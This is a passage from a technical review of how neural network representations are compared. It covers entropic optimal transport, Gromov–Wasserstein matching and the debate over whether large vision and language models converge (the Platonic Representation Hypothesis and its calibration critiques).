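The reversals concern how well similarities carry over, not which two models are most alike. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-21k's finer classes force models to represent finer details, which dominate local similarity. However, all nine ImageNet-21k models were supervised, while the ImageNet-1k group mixed training objectives, so the second reversal may partly reflect the same difference in training objective as the first. The analysis at σ = 0.2 also used up to 30,000 images per dataset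 instead of 10,000. Results at σ = 0.4 were close to those of linear CKA, so someone who tried only this bandwidth could easily have concluded that the kernel makes no difference.

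## Optimal transport: how entropic regularization changes the distance

Optimal transport matches units instead of comparing pairs of inputs, and the entropic weight ε controls how sharp the matching is. Each unit is matched to its best available partners when ε is zero, but a large ε spreads the match across all units in the other representation.

### Exact matching has no ε

The cost matrix contains the squared distances c_ij between the units of X and those of Y. The coupling is the table of weights P defined earlier, in which each row sums to 1/p_X and each column sums to 1/p_Y.

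Suppose X has two units, at positions 0 and 1 on a line, and Y has three, at 0, 0.5 and 1. (A position t can stand for responses of t/√2 and −t/√2 to two inputs, which keeps the data centered.) The cheapest coupling is:

| | Y at 0 | Y at 0.5 | Y at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X at 0 | cost 0, weight 1/3 | cost 0.25, weight 1/6 | cost 1, weight 0 |
| X at 1 | cost 1, weight 0 | cost 0.25, weight 1/6 | cost 0, weight 1/3 |

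The total cost is 2 × 0.25/6, or 0.083. Its square root, 0.29, is the soft matching distance of Khosla and Williams. Standard linear programming solvers find the coupling exactly, so the distance has no ε. The solution is sparse, with at most p_X + p_Y − 1 nonzero weights, and for equal widths it is a one-to-one pairing. Papers still need to state whether they sum or average the costs of the pairs, because for equal widths summing makes the distance √p times larger, or about 23 times for 512 units.

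A simpler method, semi-matching, pairs each unit in X with its most similar unit in Y and allows several units in X to match the same unit in Y. Khosla and Williams show that this can mislead when a wide network Z contains copies of all the units of X and Y, because X and Y each score 1 with Z even if they have nothing in common. The soft matching correlation between Z and either X or Y is 0.5, because half of Z's units have no counterpart there.

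They also tested whether individual units correspond across networks. They gradually rotated the responses of one of two image classifiers trained from different random initial weights. The matched correlation fell steadily as the rotation increased, including for networks with different architectures or training data. The original units therefore match across networks better than arbitrary mixtures of units do.

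### Sinkhorn's algorithm

Exact solvers become slow for wide layers because their running time grows roughly as p³ log p. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, made the problem much faster to solve by adding an entropy term:

$$\min_P\ \sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,c_{ij}\;+\;\varepsilon\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\log\big(p_X\,p_Y\,P_{ij}\big).$$

The second sum is zero if P spreads its weight evenly over all pairs, and positive otherwise. (Cuturi writes the strength as λ, which is 1/ε.) Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the solution in four steps:

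1. Compute K_ij = exp(−c_ij/ε) for every pair of units.
2. Multiply each row by whatever number makes it sum to 1/p_X.
3. Multiply each column by whatever number makes it sum to 1/p_Y. This usually disturbs the row sums.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Each pass takes on the order of p² operations and runs well on graphics processors. In Cuturi's tests on large problems, the algorithm was more than 100,000 times faster than exact solvers of the time.

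Entropy also makes the solution unique and smooth. *Unbalanced Optimal Transport, from Theory to Numerics* (2022) notes that the result then changes less when the data change slightly, and that it can be used as a training objective. According to *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn Divergences* (Genevay, Chizat and colleagues, 2018), the error of exact transport shrinks as n^(−1/d) for n sampled points in d dimensions, whereas the error of an entropic version shrinks as 1/√n, times a constant that depends on ε. When one matches units, each unit is a sampled point. If the units' response patterns vary along ten dimensions, halving the error could take about 1,000 times as many units with exact transport and four times as many with the entropic version, although the entropic version estimates a different quantity.

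A very small ε causes numerical problems. In double precision, exp(−x) becomes exactly zero once x exceeds about 745, so with ε = 0.001 every pair with a cost above 0.75 gets a zero in K. If a whole row is zero, step 2 divides by zero. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) describes the usual remedy of working with logarithms throughout.

That prevents the overflow, but the algorithm still needs more passes as ε shrinks. Cuturi recommends fixing the number of passes in advance, which makes it another setting, and used 20 in a test on handwritten digits. Stopping too early can change what the score measures. If ε is tiny and the algorithm stops after scaling the columns once, all of each Y unit's weight goes to its nearest unit in X. This is semi-matching, which is biased toward wide layers.

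### A reversal

Suppose system A has units at 0 and 1, B is identical to A, and C has both units at 0.5. The exact transport cost is 0 between A and B and 0.25 between A and C.

Every unit of A is at a squared distance of 0.25 from every unit of C, so all couplings between them cost 0.25, whatever ε is. Between A and B, the matching pairs cost 0 and the crossed pairs cost 1. At ε = 1, the matrix K has 1 on the diagonal and 0.37 elsewhere. Scaling its rows to sum to 0.5 gives weights of 0.37 and 0.13, the columns already have the right sums, and the cost is 2 × 0.13, or 0.27. In general,

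$$\text{cost}(A,B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{1/\varepsilon}}.$$

| ε | A and B, transport cost | A and B, entropy term included | A and C, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| very large | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The transport costs are equal at ε = 1/ln 3, or about 0.91. Above that value, A is closer to C than to B, its exact copy. The second column is therefore also the distance from A to itself, which is zero only at ε = 0.

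With a very large ε, the cost is the average squared distance over all pairs of units. This average equals the spread of the units in the first system, plus the spread in the second, plus the squared distance between the two mean response patterns. C scores well because its units have no spread. Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues (2018), in *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences*, call this the entropic bias and show that minimizing the entropic cost produces a shrunken copy of the target. The measure also loses most of the sensitivity to single units that was the reason for using it.

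The choice of reported quantity also matters, as the table's third column shows. Cuturi reports the transport cost alone, while Feydy and colleagues include the entropy term, which lowers the ε at which B and C swap ranks from 0.91 to 0.41. Between those values, two researchers with the same data and the same ε would rank B and C in opposite orders if they reported different quantities. Another common form of the entropy term leaves out the factor p_X p_Y inside the logarithm. The coupling is the same, but the reported minimum falls by ε log(p_X p_Y), so a network four times as wide gets a value 1.39ε lower because of its width alone.

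No published comparison of networks appears to show ε alone changing a ranking, so the example proves only that this can happen. Soft matching studies usually avoid the effect of ε by solving the transport problem exactly. *Representation Transfer by Optimal Transport* (Li, Grandvalet and colleagues, 2020) rejected Sinkhorn smoothing because it might blur the pairing of units, and instead used an algorithm with similar steps that converges to the exact solution.

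Their experiments compare the two extremes of ε, though for training rather than for measuring similarity. They fine-tuned a pretrained image classifier on five new datasets while penalizing the transport cost between its current units and the original ones. Accuracy averaged 84.7% with exact matching and 83.2% with the uniform coupling, the limit for very large ε. Most of the gap came from photographs of dogs (77.4% against 71.4%). On cars, the uniform coupling was ahead by 0.2 percentage points, not much more than the variation between runs.

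### The same ε on different networks

The effect of a given ε, like that of a ridge penalty, depends on the scale of the data. Multiplying all responses by ten moves the flip in the example from ε = 0.91 to ε = 91.

Preprocessing also changes how strongly a given ε regularizes. If a researcher scales each unit's responses to length 1, the squared distance between two uncorrelated units is 2, and ε = 0.1 is a mild setting. If they instead divide the whole matrix by its Frobenius norm, the squared distance is typically about 2/p, or 0.004 for 512 units. An ε of 0.1 is then 25 times that distance and makes the coupling nearly uniform.

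Cuturi's digit experiments avoided this by setting ε to between 9% and 20% of the median cost, and 11% was most often the best value. The resulting distances were about 10% above the exact ones even when ε was quite small, but they classified the digits better, so Cuturi saw no reason to get closer to the exact distance. That argument works when there is a task to optimize. A researcher who wants to know whether two networks have the same units has no such task, and a smoother distance is not necessarily more correct.

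Fixing ε relative to the median cost doesn't remove the effect of width, so comparing networks of different widths at the same relative ε is still risky. Suppose a network's units all have length 1 and are uncorrelated, and the network is matched with itself at ε = 0.5, a quarter of the median cost. With 16 units, each unit sends 78% of its weight to itself. With 512 units, it sends only 10%, because every other unit receives a small share and there are many more of them. The matched correlation of the network with itself therefore falls from 0.78 to 0.10.

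### Subtracting the self-terms

Cuturi noticed that the distance between a system and itself is not zero and suggested setting it to zero whenever the two systems are identical. This corrects the comparison of A and B, but if B's units moved very slightly, the distance would jump back to nearly 0.5 at large ε.

The Sinkhorn divergence, which Feydy and colleagues analyze, is a better solution. Writing OT_ε for the minimum with the entropy term included,

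$$S_\varepsilon(X,Y)=\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(X,Y)-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(X,X)-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(Y,Y).$$

Feydy and colleagues prove that, for Euclidean or squared Euclidean cost and any finite ε above zero, the divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two systems have the same distribution of units. The self-terms add little computation, because a symmetric version of the algorithm usually finds each one in about three passes.

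In the example, A and B are now at zero for every ε, and C is always farther away. But the divergence between A and C still shrinks as ε grows. Adding a system D, which is A with both units shifted by 0.3, shows why this matters:

| ε | A and C (units collapsed to the middle) | A and D (units shifted by 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
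| 10 | 0.006 | 0.09 |
| very large | 0 | 0.09 |

The order of C and D flips near ε = 0.63. With squared cost, as ε grows, the divergence approaches the squared distance between the two systems' mean response patterns. A and C have the same mean, so the difference between them disappears, while the shift in D remains in full. The divergence corrects the nonzero distance between a system and itself, but its rankings still depend on ε.

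The cost function affects how much is lost. If the cost is the distance rather than its square, the limit still reflects the whole distribution of units. In that limit, the distance is 0.25 between A and C and 0.15 between A and D, which is the same order as under exact transport with that cost (0.5 and 0.3).

### Matching inputs without known correspondence

All the measures so far assume that row i of both matrices belongs to the same input. Gromov–Wasserstein alignment drops this assumption and tries to recover the correspondence from the distances within each system. With D and D′ as the two tables of distances between inputs, it looks for the coupling Γ that minimizes

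$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}\big(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\big)^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}.$$

The sum is small if inputs that are close together in the first system are matched to inputs that are close together in the second. A low value does not guarantee that the matches are correct. For example, if eight colours are evenly spaced on a circle in both systems, matching each colour to the next one around the circle preserves all distances and gives a value of zero, even though every match is wrong.

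Γ appears twice in each product, so the problem is no longer a linear program. It can have many local optima, which are couplings that no small change improves but that may be far from the best. Researchers add an entropy term mainly to improve the search for a good coupling. As before, the entropic value between a system and itself is not zero. Bunne, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2019) correct this in *Learning Generative Models across Incomparable Spaces* by subtracting the self-terms when they train a network with this objective.

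Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) aligned 27 vision models with human similarity judgments of 1,854 objects. The human distances came from 4.7 million choices of the odd one out among three pictures. For each model, an automatic search tried 500 values of ε between 0.0001 and 0.001, each from a new random starting coupling. They kept the coupling with the lowest objective, computed without the entropy term, and counted how many objects it matched mainly to themselves.

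Unlike in unit matching, ε here is a search setting and not part of the measure, because all candidates are scored on the same unregularized objective. A perfect search would make ε irrelevant, but no search of this kind can guarantee the best coupling. Each model's value is therefore only an upper bound on its true distance, and the bound may be tighter for some models than for others.

The results depend heavily on which coupling the researchers keep. With the lowest-objective coupling, some CLIP models, which learn from images with captions, matched around 20% of the objects, and a few models trained with labels matched about 10%. Most other models trained with labels or captions were at chance. Takahashi and colleagues also reported, for each model, the coupling with the most correct matches among the 500. With that coupling, most of the models trained with labels or captions matched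 about 10%. Changing the selection criterion therefore reverses the result for many of these models, from no effect to an effect. One cannot attribute this reversal to ε, because every value of ε came with a different random start.

Choosing the coupling with the most correct matches requires knowing the right answers, so the selection is not unsupervised. Takahashi and colleagues allow for this by simulating the best of 500 random couplings. They describe models trained on images alone as at chance, with at most 1.46% of objects matched correctly. That is 27 objects, whereas the best of 500 random one-to-one couplings would typically match about five. The image-only models match far fewer objects than the others, but "at chance" seems too strong for the best of them.

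Readers can't tell from a single score per model which ε was selected, whether it lay at the edge of the search range, or whether other couplings had almost the same objective value but very different matches. The paper plots all the candidates for one model as an illustration. The earlier *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023), which compared how people and language models judge the similarity of colours, used the same toolbox and also tried 500 values of ε, but its range went up to 0.1, a hundred times the maximum in this search.

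A fixed range of ε can also regularize some models more strongly than others. Halving all the distances in one model would not change the exact best coupling, because the terms that involve only one system are constant, but it would double the influence of the entropy term at the same ε. Unless researchers first bring the distance tables to a common scale, searching a fixed range in effect tests larger values of ε for models with small distances.

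### Matching whole layers

*Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* describes a method that extends exact unit matching to all the layers of two networks at once. The method first solves the unit-matching problem for every pair of layers, one from each network. It then uses the resulting costs in a second transport problem that matches the layers, giving equal weight to each layer within a network. Both steps are linear programs, so there is again no ε. The remaining settings are the cost function (correlation distance in the main version), the equal weights, and whether to allow a rotation before matching the units.

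The paper scores an alignment by using the matched layers of one network to reconstruct each layer's responses to held-out inputs in the other. For six pairs of language models, the correlation averaged 0.49, compared with 0.46 when each layer used only its single best partner. Shuffling the matches between layers still gave 0.47, so blending several layers probably explains much of the advantage. For brain scans of different people, shuffling reduced the score by around 40%, which is better evidence that the method pairs the right regions.

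Equal weights can also make the matching worse, because every layer must be matched even if it has no good counterpart. Between the Base and Huge versions of ViT-MAE, a vision model trained to fill in hidden parts of images, balanced matching scored 0.149, while pairing each layer with its single best partner scored 0.417.

In a published comparison using optimal transport, allowing rotations changed the ranking of model pairs. The two versions of ViT-MAE had the lowest score of ten pairs without rotation and the third highest, 0.788, with it. The ranking changed because allowing rotation removes the requirement that individual units be similar, so a high score requires only similar geometry.

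The rotated version also beat the best single partners in all ten pairs, but that comparison is less convincing. The paper measures how closely the matched layers follow depth order, and the single-partner method with rotation scored exactly 0.50 for every pair, the value that would result if every layer were matched to the same first or last layer. A likely reason is that the rotated version uses raw reconstruction error as its cost, which favours layers with small activations.

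Solving every unit-matching problem exactly takes so much computation that the paper left rotations out of its main tests on language models and brain scans. Entropic smoothing would save time but change the distance, so the paper tried random subsampling of units instead. For one pair of language models, the score declined smoothly as the larger model kept fewer units. With rotation, the score was still nearly 0.5 when that model kept a tenth of its units.

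## Width, layer search and the claim that large models converge

Testing whether larger models are more alike means comparing models that differ in width, depth and training all at once. The best-known claim that they are is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that neural networks are converging to a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained with different data, objectives or modalities, such as images and text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and captions are the shadows, and better models supposedly recover more of the reality behind them.

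Huh and colleagues support the hypothesis with an idealized model of contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together. With enough data, the inner products between its responses become

$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(x_a\mid x_b)}{P(x_a)}+c,$$

where P(x_a | x_b) is the probability of seeing x_a near x_b, and c is a constant. The inner product is high if the two observations occur together more often than chance would predict. If every event in the world has exactly one image and one caption, two images occur together exactly as often as their captions do. An image model and a text model then learn the same inner products, up to the constant. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real captions leave things out, so the argument strictly holds only in this idealized world.

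### The original evidence

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first analyzed 78 vision models. It grouped them by how many of 19 image tasks each could solve and measured how similar their representations were on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that solved more tasks had representations more similar to one another.

The second analysis compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, using the best-matching pair of layers for each pair of models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the vision models. The highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this meant poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

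Both analyses used mutual nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 10. Huh and colleagues had first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality. They considered CKA too strict because it also compares similarities between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. The trend became clearer as they restricted kernel alignment to smaller neighbourhoods of inputs.

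The paper reports this choice openly, but the resulting evidence doesn't fully test the theory. The idealized argument predicts that all inner products agree, including the one for the orange and Bill Gates. CKA comes closer to testing that prediction than neighbour overlap does.

### How width and layer search raise the score

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić identify two reasons larger models can appear more similar without being so. One is their width, because plug-in CKA between unrelated representations rises with their effective dimension when the number of inputs is fixed. The bias also affects related representations. In a simple model with a true CKA below 1, they prove that the plug-in score approaches 1 as the width grows. When they compared vision transformers of different sizes within two families on the same 1,024 images, the score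 that chance alone could produce rose with the combined width of the two models (a correlation of 0.88). Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level depends only on the number of neighbours, k, and the number of inputs, n.

The other is the search over layers. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model should correspond to which layer of a vision model, so researchers often compare all pairs and report the maximum. With L_A and L_B layers, there are M = L_A L_B pairs. Suppose that for unrelated models every pair has an average score of μ, and the probability of exceeding μ by more than t is at most exp(−t²/2σ²), where σ describes the size of the fluctuations. The probability that at least one of the M pairs exceeds μ by that much is then at most M times as large. This bound stays small only if t is well above σ√(2 ln M), which leads to

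$$\mathbb E[\max]\le \mu+3\sigma\sqrt{\ln M}.$$

Increasing the number of pairs from 100 to 10,000 therefore raises the second term by 41%. The bound holds even if the layers are correlated, as neighbouring layers usually are, but correlation makes the actual inflation smaller. Gröger and colleagues simulated independent random layers whose width was eight times the number of inputs, and found that the maximum plug-in CKA rose steadily as the number of layers per model increased from 2 to 128.

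With 1,024 inputs, however, these fluctuations are too small to produce the trends. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, calculate that debiased CKA has a standard deviation of √(2/(n(n − 3))) when the inputs are shuffled, which is 0.0014 here. Two models with 80 and 24 layers have 1,920 pairs of layers. If their scores were independent and normally distributed, the maximum would be about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the search would add only 0.005 to the score. A similar calculation for neighbour overlap with k = 10 gives about 0.003.

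Layer search has a much larger effect on plug-in CKA because layers differ in effective dimension, and therefore in their chance scores. Taking the maximum tends to select the layers with the highest chance scores. Deeper models are usually wider, so this effect grows with model size.

### Calibration against shuffled inputs

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation null, which works for any measure:

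1. Compute the score exactly as it will be reported. If that is the maximum over all layer pairs, compute the maximum.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same random order for all its layers, and recompute the same statistic. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Sort the observed score together with the shuffled ones and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
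4. Set scores at or below τ to zero and rescale the others to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), so that a perfect score stays at 1.

If the two models are unrelated, the calibrated score is above zero at most 5% of the time. This guarantee requires the inputs to be interchangeable. If the inputs come in groups, such as several frames from each video, the shuffling has to preserve the groups.

The rescaling can reverse a ranking. In the following example, both comparisons use 1,024 inputs, and all units are uncorrelated with equal variance.

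| | First pair of models | Second pair of models |
|---|---|---|
| Units in each model | 1,024 | 256 |
| Raw plug-in CKA | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Threshold τ | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Calibrated score | 0.20 | 0.44 |

The first pair scores higher before calibration and the second pair scores higher afterwards. In this case the calibrated order is correct. Suppose each unit in one model has a correlation of ρ with one unit in the other, so that the true CKA is ρ². Applying the diagonal argument from earlier gives a plug-in score of about

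$$\frac{p+n\rho^2}{p+n}=\tau+(1-\tau)\rho^2,\qquad \tau=\frac{p}{p+n}.$$

Rescaling recovers ρ², apart from the small difference between the average shuffled score and its 95th percentile. If the two models have very different effective dimensions, it recovers ρ² only approximately, because the highest score possible with bias is then below 1.

Shuffling does not remove similarity that arises only because networks receive the same inputs. Gröger and colleagues report a calibrated CKA of zero between unrelated random networks given the same Gaussian inputs, but the fingerprinting study found that untrained language models can be quite similar. A calibrated score above zero is therefore evidence of a relationship, but training did not necessarily produce that relationship.

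### What calibration did to the trend

Gröger and colleagues applied the method to Huh and colleagues' setting. They used the same 1,024 image–text pairs, 12 language models and 17 vision models, which gives 204 model pairs. The ratio of units to inputs, p/n, ranged from 0.19 to 8. For each measure, they correlated the score with the language model's rank in predicting text.

| Measure, maximum over layer pairs | Model pairs | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
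|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 204 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 204 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 204 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Linear CKA, DINOv2 only | 48 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Procrustes similarity, DINOv2 only | 48 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 204 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 204 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

(The paper lists the fourth row under the name RV coefficient.)

They conclude that the evidence for convergence largely disappears for global geometry but remains for local neighbourhoods. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It refines the Platonic Representation Hypothesis rather than refuting it, because models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours.

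Global similarity remained, with all 204 pairs scoring significantly above chance on both linear CKA and neighbour overlap. The tendency for better language models to score higher weakened. For linear CKA it was still moderate, with a correlation of 0.45, but this estimate is quite uncertain because it comes from only 12 language models.

The method almost guarantees that neighbour overlap will be stable. With k and n fixed, τ is nearly the same for every pair, and subtracting a constant and rescaling cannot change a correlation. The result does confirm that width did not cause the trend in neighbour overlap. But it isn't further independent evidence for convergence, and Huh and colleagues had already based their main argument on this measure.

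The result for debiased CKA is harder to understand. Its average over shuffles is zero at any width, so calibration should subtract very little and leave the correlation close to 0.65, yet the correlation drops. One possible cause is layers whose responses barely vary across inputs. They bring the denominator close to zero, which makes the ratio erratic, and a search for the maximum selects the erratically high values. If the uncalibrated correlation of 0.65 is reliable, part of the global trend remains after the correction for width.

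Gröger and colleagues also argue that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close they are. Their evidence is that RBF CKA with a very narrow kernel (σ = 0.1) gave raw scores near 1 but calibrated scores near zero. This test probably could not have detected agreement. Koepke and colleagues, using the same images, measured an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between an image and its nearest neighbour in DINOv2. If responses have unit length, that is a squared distance of 0.4, and the kernel assigns such a pair a similarity of exp(−20), or 0.000000002. The kernel matrix is then practically the identity and contains almost no information about local distances. With σ = 0.5, which is wide enough to capture close neighbours, calibrated similarity appeared and rose with model size before levelling off.

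The same contrast between CKA and neighbour overlap appeared in videos. Gröger and colleagues compared the 12 language models with four sizes of the video model VideoMAE on 1,024 captioned clips. Calibrated CKA showed no trend with the size of the language model. Neighbour overlap rose clearly with language model size for the two largest video models but not for the smaller ones, which may be too weak to match any language model well. Koepke and colleagues found only a slight upward trend with a newer version of VideoMAE and none for sound recordings, whose captions were very short.

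Gröger and colleagues add that representational similarity has no true scale to check against. They therefore report whether calibrated evidence is present or absent, and do not claim to have proved that models converge in one respect and not in another.

### Can calibrating the maximum hide a real trend?

Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration may have removed the CKA trend. After shuffling, the maximum score over layers usually comes from the layers with the highest effective dimension. The real match may be in other layers, whose chance score is much lower. In that case, the method takes a score from one part of the network and subtracts a threshold set by another part.

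An example with two layer pairs per model shows the consequence. For simplicity, the threshold is equal to the average chance score.

| | Smaller language model | Larger language model |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layers: raw CKA (chance score) | 0.50 (0.10) | 0.60 (0.10) |
| Late layers: raw CKA (chance score) | 0.20 (0.15) | 0.50 (0.45) |
| Maximum before calibration | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Maximum after calibration | 0.41 | 0.27 |
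| Middle layers, calibrated by themselves | 0.44 | 0.56 |

The larger model matches the vision model better in the middle layers, and its late layers add only a high chance score. Calibrating the maximum still makes the larger model look worse.

Shi and colleagues found such a reversal in LLaMA-1, one of the families in the original study. The correlation between model size and maximum CKA was 0.68 before calibration and −0.85 afterwards. LLaMA-1 has only four sizes, so neither correlation is precise. Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from the effective dimensions of the individual models, without using the similarity between them. When they fixed the layers in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

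The permutation test is still valid for testing whether a search over all layers found more similarity than the same search would find in unrelated models. The problem arises when researchers treat the calibrated maximum as an amount of similarity and compare it across models of different sizes. For that comparison, it seems better to compute debiased CKA for each layer pair and then take the maximum, provided that layers with almost no variance are left out. The search still inflates the result, but the effect is negligible with a thousand inputs.

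Even a real difference between the CKA trend and the neighbour trend would not prove that models agree only locally. Shi and colleagues prove that two representations can order all distances identically and still have a low CKA. In their idealized contrastive model, two common training objectives lead to squared distances D and

$$g(D)=2\big(1-e^{-D/2t}\big),$$

where t is a temperature, a training setting. The function g always increases, so nearest neighbours and the order of all other distances agree perfectly. But it flattens out for large distances, which lowers CKA. Models could therefore agree globally on which inputs are closer together while spacing them differently, and neither neighbour overlap nor linear CKA tests for this directly.

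Huh and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to these critiques. On his homepage, co-author Phillip Isola presents the hypothesis as part of continuing research into how far different models learn similar representations, and lists later projects that build on it. Koepke and colleagues thank him for openly discussing their disagreements. Isola and Brian Cheung, another co-author, have since used debiased CKA alongside neighbour overlap in the study of generated tokens described earlier, so their newer results do not have the same width problem.

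### Newer models and larger collections

Koepke and colleagues tested whether the trend continued in newer models. They evaluated 55 language models in the original setting, fitted a line to the older ones, and checked how well it predicted the scores of models stronger than any in the 2024 study. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line predicted scores less accurately than the newer models' average did, with R² between −1.75 and −0.58. On two tests of ordinary language prediction and common sense, it still had some predictive value (R² of 0.49 and 0.30).

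Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the trend depends on the captions. They compared 21 language models with the vision model DINOv3 and correlated neighbour overlap with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge:

- 0.46 with the short, noisy Wikipedia captions of the original study;
- 0.26 with short synthetic captions;
- 0.66 with detailed captions written by people, both before and after calibration;
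- 0.59 with the same detailed captions after a language model had shortened them to a tenth of their length.

The stronger trend persisted when the captions were shortened, so length alone cannot explain it. Herbst and colleagues plausibly attribute it to clean and visually informative text, but the collections also contain different images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of caption quality. The trend also depends on the skill tested. With the detailed captions, the correlation was 0.73 for a science test and not significant for mathematical word problems.

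These results are compatible with those of Koepke and colleagues, because alignment can rise with capability among newer models but more slowly than expected from the trend among older ones. But Herbst and colleagues again used k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, so their result concerns the same fairly coarse neighbourhoods as the original one.

Collection size also matters. With a million images, Koepke and colleagues found that stronger language models lost their advantage at k = 10 but regained it when k was 1% of n. They therefore regard the "local" agreement that survived calibration and the "global" agreement that vanished as two views of the same coarse structure.

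They also compared measures on the ImageNet validation set, with generated captions of up to 500 words. Calibrated CKA between image and text models reached 83–92% of its value between different vision models, while RSA with rank correlation reached only 51–58%. Thus even a calibrated global measure can show strong agreement between modalities, whether or not that agreement increases with model size.

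Koepke and colleagues conclude that the gap is widest for fine detail, but one of their results does not fit this conclusion. When they compared the order of distances only among images of the same class, RSA reached 77–85% of the value for vision models. That is about as close to that value as RSA came for the coarse layout of the class averages (0.79 against 0.94), and closer than it came for the overall order of distances. The gap may therefore come partly from how distances within classes relate to distances between classes, rather than from fine detail alone.

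Huh and colleagues left open how to interpret the score of 0.16, and Herbst and colleagues provide reference points for it. With better captions, separately trained vision and language models reached an overlap above 0.3. This was higher than the overlap between CLIP's image and text encoders, which are trained to align with each other, but well below the overlap of about 0.5 between two models of the same modality.

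They also mapped the overlap for every pair of layers. On the Wikipedia images, DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B matched best at layers 21 and 30, with a score of 0.143. The final layers never gave the highest score and were sometimes far below it, so a researcher who always uses the last layer can miss much of the similarity. About 100 principal components of each layer were enough to preserve most of the overlap, although the language models had between 1,536 and 5,120 units.

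### Noisy captions

The choice of a single caption can also change which model appears closest to a vision model. One person may describe a photograph as "a dog on a beach" and another as "a sunny afternoon by the sea". A language model responds partly to the scene and partly to the wording, and the second part lowers the similarity to an image model. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, separates the two:

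$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{observed}}=\mathrm{CKA}^{*}\,A_X\,A_Y,\qquad A=\frac{\lVert B\rVert_F}{\lVert B+W/r\rVert_F}.$$

CKA* compares models by their average response to each scene, taken over all the captions or video frames that could represent it. For each model, B is the covariance of these averages, W is the covariance due to wording or choice of frames, and r is the number of captions or sets of frames averaged. The reliability A is 1 if wording or choice of frames has no effect. Two language models with the same CKA* of 0.5 but reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 would score 0.45 and 0.30 against an image model with a reliability of 1.

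Kutlu estimated these quantities with debiased HSIC for 16 language models and DINOv2, using 3,200 images and 5,000 video clips with several captions each. For the videos, estimates from two captions predicted the CKA from averaging 6, 12 or 18 captions to within 0.004 on average, which strongly supports the formula.

With single captions, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters scored higher than every language model with 7 billion parameters, but after the correction it fell behind the Pythia family of language models on the videos. Within that family, the uncorrected score fell as the models grew, largely because the larger models were more sensitive to the captions' wording. After the correction, the trend with size differed between the images and the videos. Adding more scenes would not remove the noise from wording, because each scene would still have only one caption. Shuffling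 the captions would not remove it either, because shuffled captions are just as noisy.

In these tests, the original neighbour-overlap trend holds for the models, captions and neighbourhood size that Huh and colleagues used. Only the global trend reverses, and that reversal depends on calibrating the maximum over layers. The stronger claim that models are approaching one common representation lacks comparable support, because agreement between modalities remains well below agreement within them and the trend changes with the captions, the benchmark and the scale of comparison.

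### More training data can make networks less alike

In all these studies, the number of inputs is the number used to *compare* trained models. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, instead vary the number of examples used to *train* the models. They train identical networks on separate noisy datasets and compare them on a common test set, so changes in similarity reflect what the networks learned rather than a bias from having too few evaluation inputs.

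For a simple linear network with two layers, they derive the correlation between the learned representations. If r is the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and SNR is the ratio of signal to noise in the training data, the correlation is

$$\rho=\begin{cases}\dfrac{r\,\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+1/(1-r)}, & r<1,\\[2ex]\dfrac{\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+1/(r-1)}, & r>1.\end{cases}$$

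With an SNR of 10, the correlation rises from 0.09 at r = 0.1 to 0.53 at r = 0.7, falls to zero as r approaches 1, and recovers to 0.91 at r = 2. Near r = 1, the network has just enough freedom to fit every training example, including its noise, so two networks trained with different noise learn very different things. Less noise always makes the networks more alike. More data does too, except just below r = 1, where it makes them less alike.

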